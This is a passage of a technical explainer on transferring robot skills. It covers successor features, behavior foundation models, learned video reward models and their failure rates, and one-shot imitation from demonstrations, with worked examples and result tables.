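Counting visits to every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, the weights are the same at every step and can move outside the average:

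$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_{t+1} \cdot w\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\right]}_{\psi^{\pi}(s,a)} \cdot\; w$$

The *successor features* $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the discounted amounts of each feature that the policy $\pi$ will collect after action $a$ in state $s$. They are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, computed separately for each state and first action. With one feature per state, they reduce to Dayan's counts.

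In the office, one feature marks arrival at the coffee machine and the other marks a step onto the carpet. The machine is four moves away across the carpet or five over the tiles. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's two policies have these successor features at the desk:

| First move, then policy | Coffee | Carpet | Value with weights 10 and 0 | Value with weights 10 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
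| Carpet, then "fetch coffee" | 0.73 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 4.58 |
| Tiles, then "fetch coffee" | 0.66 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Carpet, then "avoid the carpet" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tiles, then "avoid the carpet" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the "fetch coffee" policy stays on the tiles because, once it has moved one step along them, they are the shortest route to the machine.

### Generalized policy improvement

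*Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) tries out every action on paper, followed by each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

With the new weights, the robot sets off along the tiles and earns 6.56 points. The "fetch coffee" policy would earn 4.58 and the "avoid the carpet" policy would earn nothing. Without practising the new task, the robot has found a route that neither policy would have taken from the desk. If the carpet penalty were below about 0.27 points per step, the robot would cross the carpet.

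Adding up the value each policy predicts for its own reward can lead the robot to choose the wrong move. With a penalty of half a point per carpet step, the totals are 7.29 − 0.5 = 6.79 for the carpet and 6.56 for the tiles, so the robot would choose the carpet, even though crossing it is worth only 5.94. The carpet's total is too high because the value from the "avoid the carpet" policy is calculated as if the robot will step straight off again, which it won't do if it is fetching coffee.

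Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy in every state, apart from a penalty for errors:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. At a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.05 could cost a full point. A second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new weights $w$. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the loss is at most

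$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector. In the office, the nearest old weights are one point away, so the bound allows a loss of 20 points even though the robot loses nothing. It says something useful only about tasks that are very close to an old one.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated building with four rooms, an agent faced 250 tasks in a row, each with new random rewards for three kinds of object. Successor features with GPI averaged more than twice the score of another method that reused old policies, which scored about twice as much as ordinary reinforcement learning. On a simulated arm, training on four targets also improved performance on eight others. But the researchers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the agent did not have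 to discover what a new target was.

GPI can also miss the best solution. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, describe a commuter with two cafés on the way to the office. When the commuter wants both coffee and food, the best route visits café A and then café B. GPI finds this route only if some stored policy already goes from A to B. In a grid experiment, an agent with one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food, although it had never learned to avoid anything, but an agent trained on that task from scratch eventually did better.

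### Learning the parts from demonstrations

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, infer the features, the successor features and the weights from demonstrators who pursue different, unknown goals. The learner knows only which demonstrator produced each run. All demonstrators share the features $\phi$, but each has her own successor features $\psi_k$ and weights $w_k$. Training alternates between two steps:

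1. Adjust $\psi_k$ and $w_k$ so that $\psi_k \cdot w_k$ predicts the demonstrator's actions under the action-by-action model. This is behavioral cloning with the policy written as a dot product.
2. Adjust the features and successor features so that $\phi(s_t,a_t) = \psi_k(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\psi_k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$.

The inferred reward is $\phi \cdot w_k$. Like IQ-Learn, the method works backward from values to a reward, and Filos and colleagues prove that this reward is correct only up to potential shaping. Using new weights in the same environment is therefore safe, but IQ-Learn failed on the disabled ant, so this method may also fail under new dynamics. The size of $w_k$ also reflects how single-mindedly the demonstrator pursues her goal, so the problem of scale arises here too.

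When the learner gets a task of its own, it estimates the new weights from the rewards it receives and uses GPI over its own policy and the demonstrators'. At each step it can borrow from whichever demonstrator is most useful. In a grid of colored coins, Filos and colleagues compared it with SQIL, an imitation method that also learns by practice:

| New task | SQIL, no practice | PsiPhi, no practice | PsiPhi, one episode |
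|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect one color, avoid the other | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Avoid both | −1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

SQIL had not improved after one episode but reached 1.0 on every task within 100. This is good evidence that separating goals from their consequences speeds up learning. The middle column is a useful corrective, though. Without a few rewards to reveal the new weights, the learned parts helped only a little. (Methods that learn from earlier tasks which rewards are likely address that gap.)

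The inferred rewards helped less when the task stayed the same. On a simulated roundabout, an agent trained on them reached 92% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, while a cloned policy reached 81%. In a fruit-collecting game, the agent trained on inferred rewards reached 35% and the cloned policy 37%.

Successor features can also be used purely for imitation. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between the demonstrator's successor features and the learner's as the reward weights. If the demonstrator fetches coffee over the tiles and the learner crosses the carpet, the difference is −0.07 for coffee and −2.71 for carpet, so the learner starts to avoid the carpet. If it then stops fetching coffee, the coffee weight becomes +0.66, which rewards it for fetching coffee again.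 Once the two sets of successor features match, every weight is zero, so no reward is left to reuse on a new task.

When given one demonstration without actions, this method had an average score 16% higher than its competitors' on ten simulated control tasks. It trained for a million steps in the demonstrator's environment, so the result is about imitation, not transfer. Jain and colleagues got the best results with features trained to predict the next state. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) supports a similar approach for larger pretrained models.

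### Turning a demonstration into a task vector

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *behavior foundation model* as a model that, for a given dynamical system, produces near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no extra computation.

The version that Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, use for imitation has two networks and a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each task vector $z$. The network $B(s)$ compresses a state into a vector. The other, $F(s,a,z)$, describes where $\pi_z$ will go, so that $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$ estimates how much discounted time it will spend at $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. Training uses exploratory data with no rewards. Afterwards, a reward or a demonstration becomes a task vector by simple averaging:

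$$z_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right], \qquad z_{\text{demo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

The first formula averages over the training data, and the second averages over the states the demonstrator visited. The second is a special case of the first, with a reward on the states she visited that is scaled up where those states are rare in the training data. Because the first formula is linear in the reward, the vector for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors. With a perfect model, the robot could add its coffee and carpet vectors and immediately have the right policy for the combined reward.

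Pirotta and colleagues gave each method one demonstration on each of 21 simulated tasks. Scores are percentages of the demonstrator's reward.

| Method | Score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 30.9% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward built from the demonstration (TD3-IL) | 70.0% | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| Cloning, but only among the prepared policies | 68.2% | 1 minute |
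| Averaged task vector | 68.8% | Under 5 seconds |

The times leave out pretraining, which each environment needs once. The methods in the last two rows do almost equally well, though one picks the pretrained policy that best predicts the demonstrator's actions and the other treats the demonstration as a reward. Cloning more than doubled its score when it chose only among policies that were already sensible for some reward. In an unchanged environment, pretraining mattered far more than whether the learner copied actions or used a reward.

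Errors in the model may make the imitator perform worse than the demonstrator, even with unlimited demonstrations. Pirotta and colleagues suggest further training to address this. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) examines how to adapt such models quickly.

Complicated bodies make pretraining harder, because random exploration rarely produces useful movement and the policies tend to collapse into a few poor ones. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore used recordings of human motion to train Meta Motivo, the model in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. A classifier pushes each policy toward the states in the recording that shares its task vector. Meta Motivo controls a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts and accepts a movement, a pose or a reward as its prompt. It was competitive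 with methods trained for one task at a time. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used the same three kinds of prompt to control a real Unitree G1 humanoid, without retraining for each task.

### New tasks in the same world

Successor features depend on the dynamics in which the robot learned them. If somebody blocks the far end of the tiled route, the stored value of going that way is still 6.56, so the robot takes the route and pushes against the obstacle, as the cloned policy did in the maze. The weights are still correct, but the robot has to relearn $\psi$ through practice.

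*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) reports that the usual way of turning demonstrations into task vectors is brittle when the dynamics change. Its method instead chooses the vector that does best in the worst case across a set of possible dynamics, which made imitation significantly more robust without new pretraining. BFM-Zero addresses the problem during training, by varying the simulated dynamics and giving the policy a history of past steps. Its success on a real robot suggests that this approach can cover the gap between a simulator and the real robot, though that gap is a smaller change than the loss of a leg.

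The learned features also limit which rewards can be expressed. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the retrieved policy is optimal if the new reward is a weighted sum of these features. If the robot now has to avoid wet floors and no feature detects water, no set of weights can express the task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. This is plausible when the missing part of the reward is small. At a discount factor of 0.9, ignoring up to 0.1 points per step changes a policy's value by at most one point. The missing part is much larger if a wet floor destroys the robot.

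Some requests are not weighted sums. "Bring coffee or tea" should earn one point for either drink and one point for both, but weights of one point each give two points for both, so the robot makes an unnecessary second trip. "Get the coffee, then go to the meeting room" has a similar problem, because a plain sum rewards reaching the room with or without the coffee. A designer can fix both problems by adding features such as "first drink delivered" or "in the room with coffee". The state must hold enough memory to compute these features, and the designer must add them before the robot learns its successor features.

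The averaged task vector also ignores the order of the demonstrator's states. This did little harm in Pirotta and colleagues' tests, where the states included speeds and so showed which way the body was moving. For sequences such as a series of yoga poses, they used a different method, which always targets a state a few steps ahead in the demonstration. This method preserves the order, but it can follow only that one demonstration and has no target once it ends.

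## Learning robot rewards from human demonstrations

An averaged task vector needs demonstrations recorded as a list of states that the learner's own body could be in. A video of a person's hand does not provide that, because it contains no motor commands for a robot and the hand has joints that a gripper lacks. Some robot policies are trained directly on human hand motion, but a reward can be based on what happens to the objects, without reference to the hand.

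In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person might scoop up all five at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. The movements differ, but videos of both start with an empty cup and end with a full one, so a reward can measure progress on the task.

### Lining up videos of different bodies

XIRL learns such a reward from videos of several bodies doing the same task. The videos do not need labels for the actions taken, the body shown, or which frames correspond.

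1. A neural network $\phi$, the *encoder*, learns to turn each frame into a list of 32 numbers, so that frames showing equal progress get similar lists.
2. The learner averages the lists for the last frames of all the videos. This average, $g$, represents the finished task.
3. A new body practices with a reward for being close to $g$:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ only sets the scale of the reward.

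The encoder's training method is *temporal cycle-consistency*. For frame 40 of a video of a hand, the method finds the most similar moment in a gripper's video, then searches the hand's video for the moment most similar to that one. With a good encoder, the second search returns to frame 40. If it ends at frame 55 instead, the loss is $(55-40)^2 = 225$, and training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce it. An encoder that gave every frame the same list would also have a high loss, because the search would always end in the middle of the video.

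The loss penalizes only inconsistent matches, so it does not guarantee that the distance to $g$ shrinks steadily as the task advances. But in the successful and failed runs that Zakka and colleagues plotted, the learned reward correlated highly with the true one.

Their main test was a simulated sweeping task, adapted from the MAGICAL benchmark, in which an agent pushes three objects into a zone. The four bodies were a gripper and three sticks of different lengths. The long stick could sweep all three objects at once, while the gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long. For each body, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of the other three, then used it to train that body. The new bodies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with three other learned rewards. Some also learned faster than with the true reward, which came only at the end of a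 run.

They also learned a reward from videos of real people and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm needed less practice than with an earlier method that relied on people to pair human and robot frames. None of the policies ran on a real robot. The videos contained no actions, so there was no cloned policy to compare with. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out another limit, which is that XIRL assumes every demonstration succeeds.

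Other early methods used human video differently. AVID (2019) turned frames of a person into frames of a robot and built a reward from them. DVD (2021) trained a classifier to decide whether two videos show the same task, so that a robot's attempt could be judged against a person's video. VIP and LIV (both 2023) learned value functions from human video. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes VIP as measuring progress toward a goal image, while LIV also links images to written goals.

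### One reward model for many tasks

XIRL needs new videos for every task. Since 2025, much of the work has aimed to build a single *reward model* that takes a video and a written instruction and scores how well the robot is doing, even on tasks that weren't in the model's training data. Most of these models build on vision-language models, which are already trained on huge collections of images and text. People usually still give the demonstrations, but they steer a robot instead of using their own hands.

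Such demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a reward model could fit them by raising its score over time, whatever the robot does. The main reward models differ in how they prevent this.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict a robot's progress on a task from video, and plays part of each training video backward. If a robot picks up a cup in 100 frames, for example, ReWiND might stop at frame 60 and rewind 20 frames, so that the robot seems to drop the cup. The model then has to predict progress that rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. It also has to predict zero when the video and the instruction don't match. The training data were about 356,000 robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, plus five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings.

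On 17 new simulated tasks, the correlation between ReWiND's score and elapsed time in successful demonstrations was 0.83. LIV, which had learned from videos of people in kitchens, got −0.03, or 0.55 after further training on 100 demonstrations from the simulator. However, a score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test, as Liang, Lin and colleagues confirmed. Checking whether a model ranks failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order is more informative. ReWiND's rank correlation on that test was 0.82, but only 0.56 when it was trained without rewound videos.

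Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create artificial failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video gets partial credit for "place the pepper on the shelf" and none for "clean the pot". They also make failures by cutting successful videos short. Their training set has about 45,000 examples, all of robots, with scores from 1 to 5. On tasks with new descriptions, the larger of their two models was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models, but it was off by about 1.4 points on videos of one two-armed robot. Training the smaller model without the artificial failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45.

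*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds real failures to the training data. A successful attempt is easy to rank above a failed one, even though it is hard to say how much progress the failed one has made at each moment. Robometer therefore learns both to predict progress in successful videos and to pick the better of two videos. Its training data include over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

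They tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, covering six kinds of body, three of which were new to the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, its ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. A version that only predicted progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the training data, so the comparisons contributed more than the failures.

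The next table shows what happened when real robots practiced with these rewards.

| Reward | Robot and task | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Two-armed robot, average of five tasks | One hour | 12% | 68% |
| RoboReward 8B | One arm, moving a toy monkey | 6,000 steps | 5% | 50% |
| Human judge | Same | 6,000 steps | 5% | 75% |
| RoboReward 8B | Same arm, opening a drawer | 6,000 steps | 10% | 80% |
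| Human judge | Same | 6,000 steps | 10% | 90% |
| Robometer | Another arm, one-stage task | Up to 45 minutes | 20% | 85% |
| RoboReward 4B | Same | Same number of steps | 20% | 55% |

These gains are large, and most of the tasks were new to the reward models. However, two of ReWiND's five tasks were not new, so its average overstates its improvement on new tasks. The RoboReward and Robometer figures each come from 20 trials, so a 10-point difference reflects only two trials.

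The policies in the RoboReward and Robometer tests were first trained to copy demonstrations, and the learned rewards then improved them. The results don't show how well a reward would work without a copied policy to start from. Zhang and colleagues found that ReWiND's reward did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task, partly because unlearning the wrong behavior takes a long time.

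### How often failure earns a high score

In the Robometer comparison, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and trained the robot to repeat the mistake.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) measured how common such errors are. They collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gets 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 0.77. When one model whose reasoning they examined made errors, it tended to declare success on ambiguous evidence.

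Robot-specific training did not help. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below the 0.69 of a general-purpose model of similar size, although it had ranked first on its own benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because RoboReward grades from 1 to 5 but was asked for a yes or no. But five specialist models all did worse than the general models they were built from, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to their training data.

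Newer models still make these mistakes. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of real robots. They looked at failed attempts that resembled success, such as wiping a table without removing the stain or putting an object in the wrong place. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol scored few of these failures as high as a typical success, but three other models scored at least half of them that high.

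All the models were poor at detecting setbacks. When the task went backward, such as when the robot knocked over a shelf of books, Robometer lowered its score in 26% of cases and the smaller RoboReward model in 4%. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 36% when it compared pairs of frames. The models that detected half or more of the setbacks also flagged many that had not happened.

The best final scores are therefore good enough to pick the better of two finished attempts. A reward used to train a policy has to be more reliable, because optimization pushes the policy toward whatever behavior the reward overrates. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a policy on Robometer's scores and found that successes and wrong-object failures both increased. The same training with the simulator's true completion signal increased only successes. A researcher who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement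 and missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

Some of these errors are avoidable. A model that is asked directly how much progress a robot has made tends to report progress even in failed attempts, so *D&A* (2026) has the model describe the video before judging it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) instead uses demonstrations to improve the instructions given to the judging model. A real robot trained with the resulting reward to put a lid on a pot did about as well as when it was trained with a hand-written test of success. With the original instructions, the judging model marked many failures as successes, and the robot learned a much weaker policy.

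### What a video leaves out

Most of the studies use short tabletop tasks with results that are easy to see, such as an open drawer or a cup on a plate. In FailBench, the models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. The decisive detail may take up only a few dozen pixels, but cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score by only 2.3 points.

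Sometimes the camera doesn't show the result. More than a third of the single camera views that Liang, Lin and colleagues labeled gave partial or insufficient evidence. None of the models they tested had an output to indicate insufficient evidence, and when no view showed the task, most of the models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress.

Force and care are even harder to judge because Robometer has no access to contact forces or to how secure a grip is, so it can't recognize a problem with either until something visibly goes wrong. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that three leading reward models gave more credit than human judges would to unsafe contact, clumsy execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task.

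Copying may have an advantage here. If a careful person steers a robot to set down a glass, a policy trained to copy those commands may keep some of the gentleness, even though nobody scored it. A reward for "glass on the table" would be just as high if the robot banged the glass down without breaking it.

### The cost of practice

In these experiments, a person still had to reset the objects between attempts, although the reward models were meant to save human labor. The RoboReward runs lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each task took at least 86 attempts. ReWiND also relied on a person to signal success.

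A learned reward saves little work as long as a person has to be present anyway. That person can mark each attempt as a success or failure by pressing a button, and in the RoboReward tests, a human judge's yes-or-no verdicts produced better policies than the reward model's scores. A learned reward would save much more work if robots could reset their own scenes or if one person supervised many robots.

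That time could instead be spent recording demonstrations of the new task and cloning them. If one demonstration took a minute, including the reset, an hour would yield 60. ReWiND's real robot started from a policy trained on only 10 demonstrations per task, so 60 more could have made a large difference. None of the three main comparisons on real robots included this option, so they do not show that an hour of practice is better than an hour of demonstrating.

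ReWiND's reward also required 75 to 100 demonstrations in the robot's own surroundings before practice began. Those demonstrations can serve many later tasks, whereas demonstrations for cloning mainly help with the task they show. But each new task still requires its own practice, and a policy that starts with a 5% success rate will fail in most of its early attempts. Those failures are harmless when the robot is handling a toy monkey, but they could break a glass.

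## Learning a new task from one or a few demonstrations

Practicing with a learned reward and cloning dozens of demonstrations both take time for every new task. A robot can avoid most of that work if it has already trained on demonstrations of many other tasks and learned how a demonstration relates to the right actions. It can then copy a new task after seeing it once. Researchers call this *one-shot imitation*, and they call the earlier training *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

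### Two ways to prepare a policy

The more direct way is to make the demonstration an input to the policy. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, d)$, where $o$ is the robot's current observation and $d$ is a full demonstration. Each training example used two demonstrations of the same task, with the objects starting in different positions. The network received the first demonstration and one observation from the second, and was trained to predict the demonstrator's action at that moment. Replaying the actions from the first demonstration would fail because the objects were in different places.

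Their network controlled a simulated arm that stacked up to 10 blocks. The network trained on 140 arrangements, with 1,000 demonstrations of each, and then had to build 43 new arrangements after one demonstration of each. On arrangements with many steps, it did better when it received the whole demonstration, even though a picture of the finished towers would have been enough to identify the task. The whole demonstration possibly helped by showing which block to stack first.

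The other way is to adapt the network's weights. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, looked for starting weights $\theta$ from which a single gradient step on one demonstration gives a good policy. For each training task $i$, they took two demonstrations, $d_i$ and $d'_i$, and alternated two updates:

$$\text{inner:}\quad \theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, d_i) \qquad\qquad \text{outer:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta'_i;\, d'_i)$$

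Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The inner update adapts the policy to one demonstration. The outer update changes the starting weights so that the *adapted* policy better predicts the other demonstration. For a new task, the robot needs only the inner update.

Suppose a policy has a single weight, the point along a shelf where it puts a cup. With squared error and $\alpha = 0.25$, the inner update moves this point halfway from its starting value to the demonstrated one. The outer updates bring the starting value to the average of the training tasks, say 50 centimeters. If someone then demonstrates 60 centimeters, the robot puts the cup at 55, only 5 centimeters short, but if she demonstrates 150, the robot puts it at 100, which is 50 centimeters short. The starting weights act as a *prior*,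 an expectation about the task that the learner combines with the demonstration.

Finn and colleagues trained a real robot arm on about 1,300 demonstrations of placing an item into one of three containers. After one demonstration with new objects, it put the item in the right container in 90% of attempts. A network that took the demonstration as an input succeeded in 25%, probably because it needed far more training data.

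With a video of a person, the inner update has no action error to reduce. Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, therefore learned the inner loss as well:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\psi}(\theta;\, d^{\text{human}}) \qquad\qquad (\theta, \psi) \leftarrow (\theta, \psi) - \beta\, \nabla_{\theta,\psi}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\phi;\, d^{\text{robot}})$$

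The learned loss $\mathcal{L}_\psi$ is a small network that takes as input the policy's activations over the course of the video. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the ordinary cloning loss, computed on a robot's demonstration of the same task. After one human video with a new object, the robot succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at placing, 88.9% at pushing and 80.0% at picking up and placing. It had practiced all these motions in training, so the video mainly showed it which object to use. Yu and colleagues note that it did not learn any entirely new motions.

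These results are now mainly of historical interest, but recent systems still use both mechanisms.

### One demonstration that selects a reward

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) applied the same inner and outer updates to a reward network. Their loss measures how improbable the demonstrations are under the maximum-entropy model. Training produces a starting reward that can be adapted to a new task with a few demonstrations.

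The experiment used simulated houses, where an agent had to reach an object or carry it to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, the agent received five demonstrations of each new task.

| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained reward | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Reward pretrained on all tasks together | 60.8% | 73.3% |
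| Behavioral cloning | 4.3% | 9.4% |

Ordinary pretraining was worse than no pretraining, so experience with other tasks helped only when the training prepared the reward for adaptation. The cloning result is weak evidence about one-shot imitation, because the comparison included no imitator that had learned to adapt from demonstrations.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) did make that comparison. Its method, PEMIRL, compresses a demonstration into a short list of numbers $m$, which both a policy and a reward take as input. PEMIRL splits the reward into two parts, as AIRL does. An extra training objective makes $m$ recoverable from the behavior that the reward produces. Without this objective, the reward might not depend on the demonstration.

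When the dynamics stayed the same, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the better of two meta-trained imitators on each of four simulated tasks. Yu and colleagues then gave the learner one demonstration and changed the environment, either by moving a barrier in a maze or by disabling a simulated ant's front legs.

| What the learner used after the change | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
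| Meta-trained imitator, unchanged | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| PEMIRL's own policy, unchanged | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| PEMIRL's reward, re-optimized | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| AIRL's reward, re-optimized | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| True reward, optimized directly | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The second and third rows come from the same training run and the same kind of demonstration, but only the re-optimized reward worked. The policy had identified the task well enough to succeed in the original environment, so the change in dynamics caused its failure. AIRL's reward was also re-optimized in the changed environment, but it failed because it averaged over all the training tasks.

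This is the clearest evidence that a reward inferred from one demonstration can still work after a change that makes one-shot copying fail. However, the new policies needed 5.4 million steps of practice in the maze and 18 million on the ant, while the imitators had none. The ant also had only two possible tasks, running forward and running backward, so the demonstration only had to show which one was meant.

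### Recent robots and what "unseen" means

Most recent work on real robots has gone back to copying, because a person who demonstrates a task wants the robot to do it at once. In *in-context imitation*, the robot's network takes the demonstration as input and its weights stay fixed. Duan and colleagues' work did the same, but the recent networks and training sets are much more varied.

In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) trained a network almost entirely on made-up tasks. Their simulator scattered random objects and chose random points near them for a gripper to visit in order. Repeating the same sequence with the objects rearranged gave several demonstrations of one "task", and the network learned to predict one from the others. The tasks had no purpose, but they taught the network to carry movements over to new arrangements. The network needs the intermediate steps of each demonstration,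 and performed poorly when given only the end.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello et al., 2025) describes an even simpler method, MT3, which stores every demonstration and retrieves the most suitable one. It uses a written description of the task to find demonstrations of the right skill, then chooses one by the object's shape and position. The robot lines up its gripper with the object as in that demonstration and replays the recorded motion. One person taught it 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. In controlled tests, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed a single policy cloned from 50 per task. Cloning improved faster as the data grew, however, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually. MT3 also cannot blend two demonstrations when a new object needs a motion between them.

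Both systems still need demonstrations in a form the robot can use. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a single video of a person. They trained on about 21,000 pairs of human and robot videos covering 635 tasks. For three quarters of the pairs, they used a video generator to replace the robot's arm with a human one, which kept every movement synchronized with the robot's recorded actions.

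| System | What it receives | What is new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Policy, simulation | Two demonstrations | 12 tasks outside its training | 82% |
| Instant Policy, real robot | Two demonstrations | 16 everyday tasks, same objects in new positions | 88.75% |
| Instant Policy, real robot | One demonstration | Objects with new shapes | 40% |
| Instant Policy, real robot | Four demonstrations, each with a different object | Objects with new shapes | 90% |
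| MT3 | One demonstration | New positions and clutter | 78.25% |
| MT3 | A description, but no new demonstration | New objects, familiar skills | 68% |
| Entangle, real robot | One human video | Six tasks outside its training | 83.5 points out of 100 |
| Entangle, simulation | One human video | Seven tasks outside its training | 69.5% |

The results are not directly comparable, because "unseen" can mean a new position, a new object or a new task. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) separated new variations of a trained task from tasks absent from training, and noted that earlier work had evaluated each robot within a single task. By that standard, MT3's 68% applies to new variations, while Entangle's results apply to new tasks. *ContextFlow* (2026) reports that in-context imitation matched large robot policies given extra training for each task, but describes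 its tests as unseen *configurations*.

Entangle can also work when the scene differs from the video. Given a video of a person sweeping a plastic block into a dustpan with a brush, the robot used a banana to sweep a wooden block into a cardboard box. This is still copying, but the robot carried over more than the hand's path.

Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) found in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* that the number of different training tasks, rather than the number of demonstrations per task, was a key factor in a policy's ability to learn a new task from one demonstration. They trained a policy on 2,000 simulated drawings with only five demonstrations each. When given one demonstration of a new drawing, the policy had 80.7% less error than one given a picture of the finished drawing.

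Training can also teach a network to ignore the demonstration. If every training scene with a brush and a dustpan is a sweeping task, the network can infer the task from the objects alone. Xiang and colleagues therefore compare the network's predicted actions with several recorded ways of doing the same task and reward it for being closest to the one in the demonstration video, so identifying the task is not enough.

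### What one demonstration leaves open

Suppose a person moves a red cup to the left. She may want the robot to move cups, move red things, or clear that spot. The next scene contains a blue cup, a red plate, and a green box where the red cup stood. The robot should move a different object under each reading. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on in-context imitation, makes the same point about cluttered scenes, where identical actions can serve different objectives.

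Duan and colleagues wrote that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task", but they acknowledged that one demonstration may not be enough to determine the objective. The learner then has to infer the objective partly from its prior expectations, as a child does after watching an adult once.

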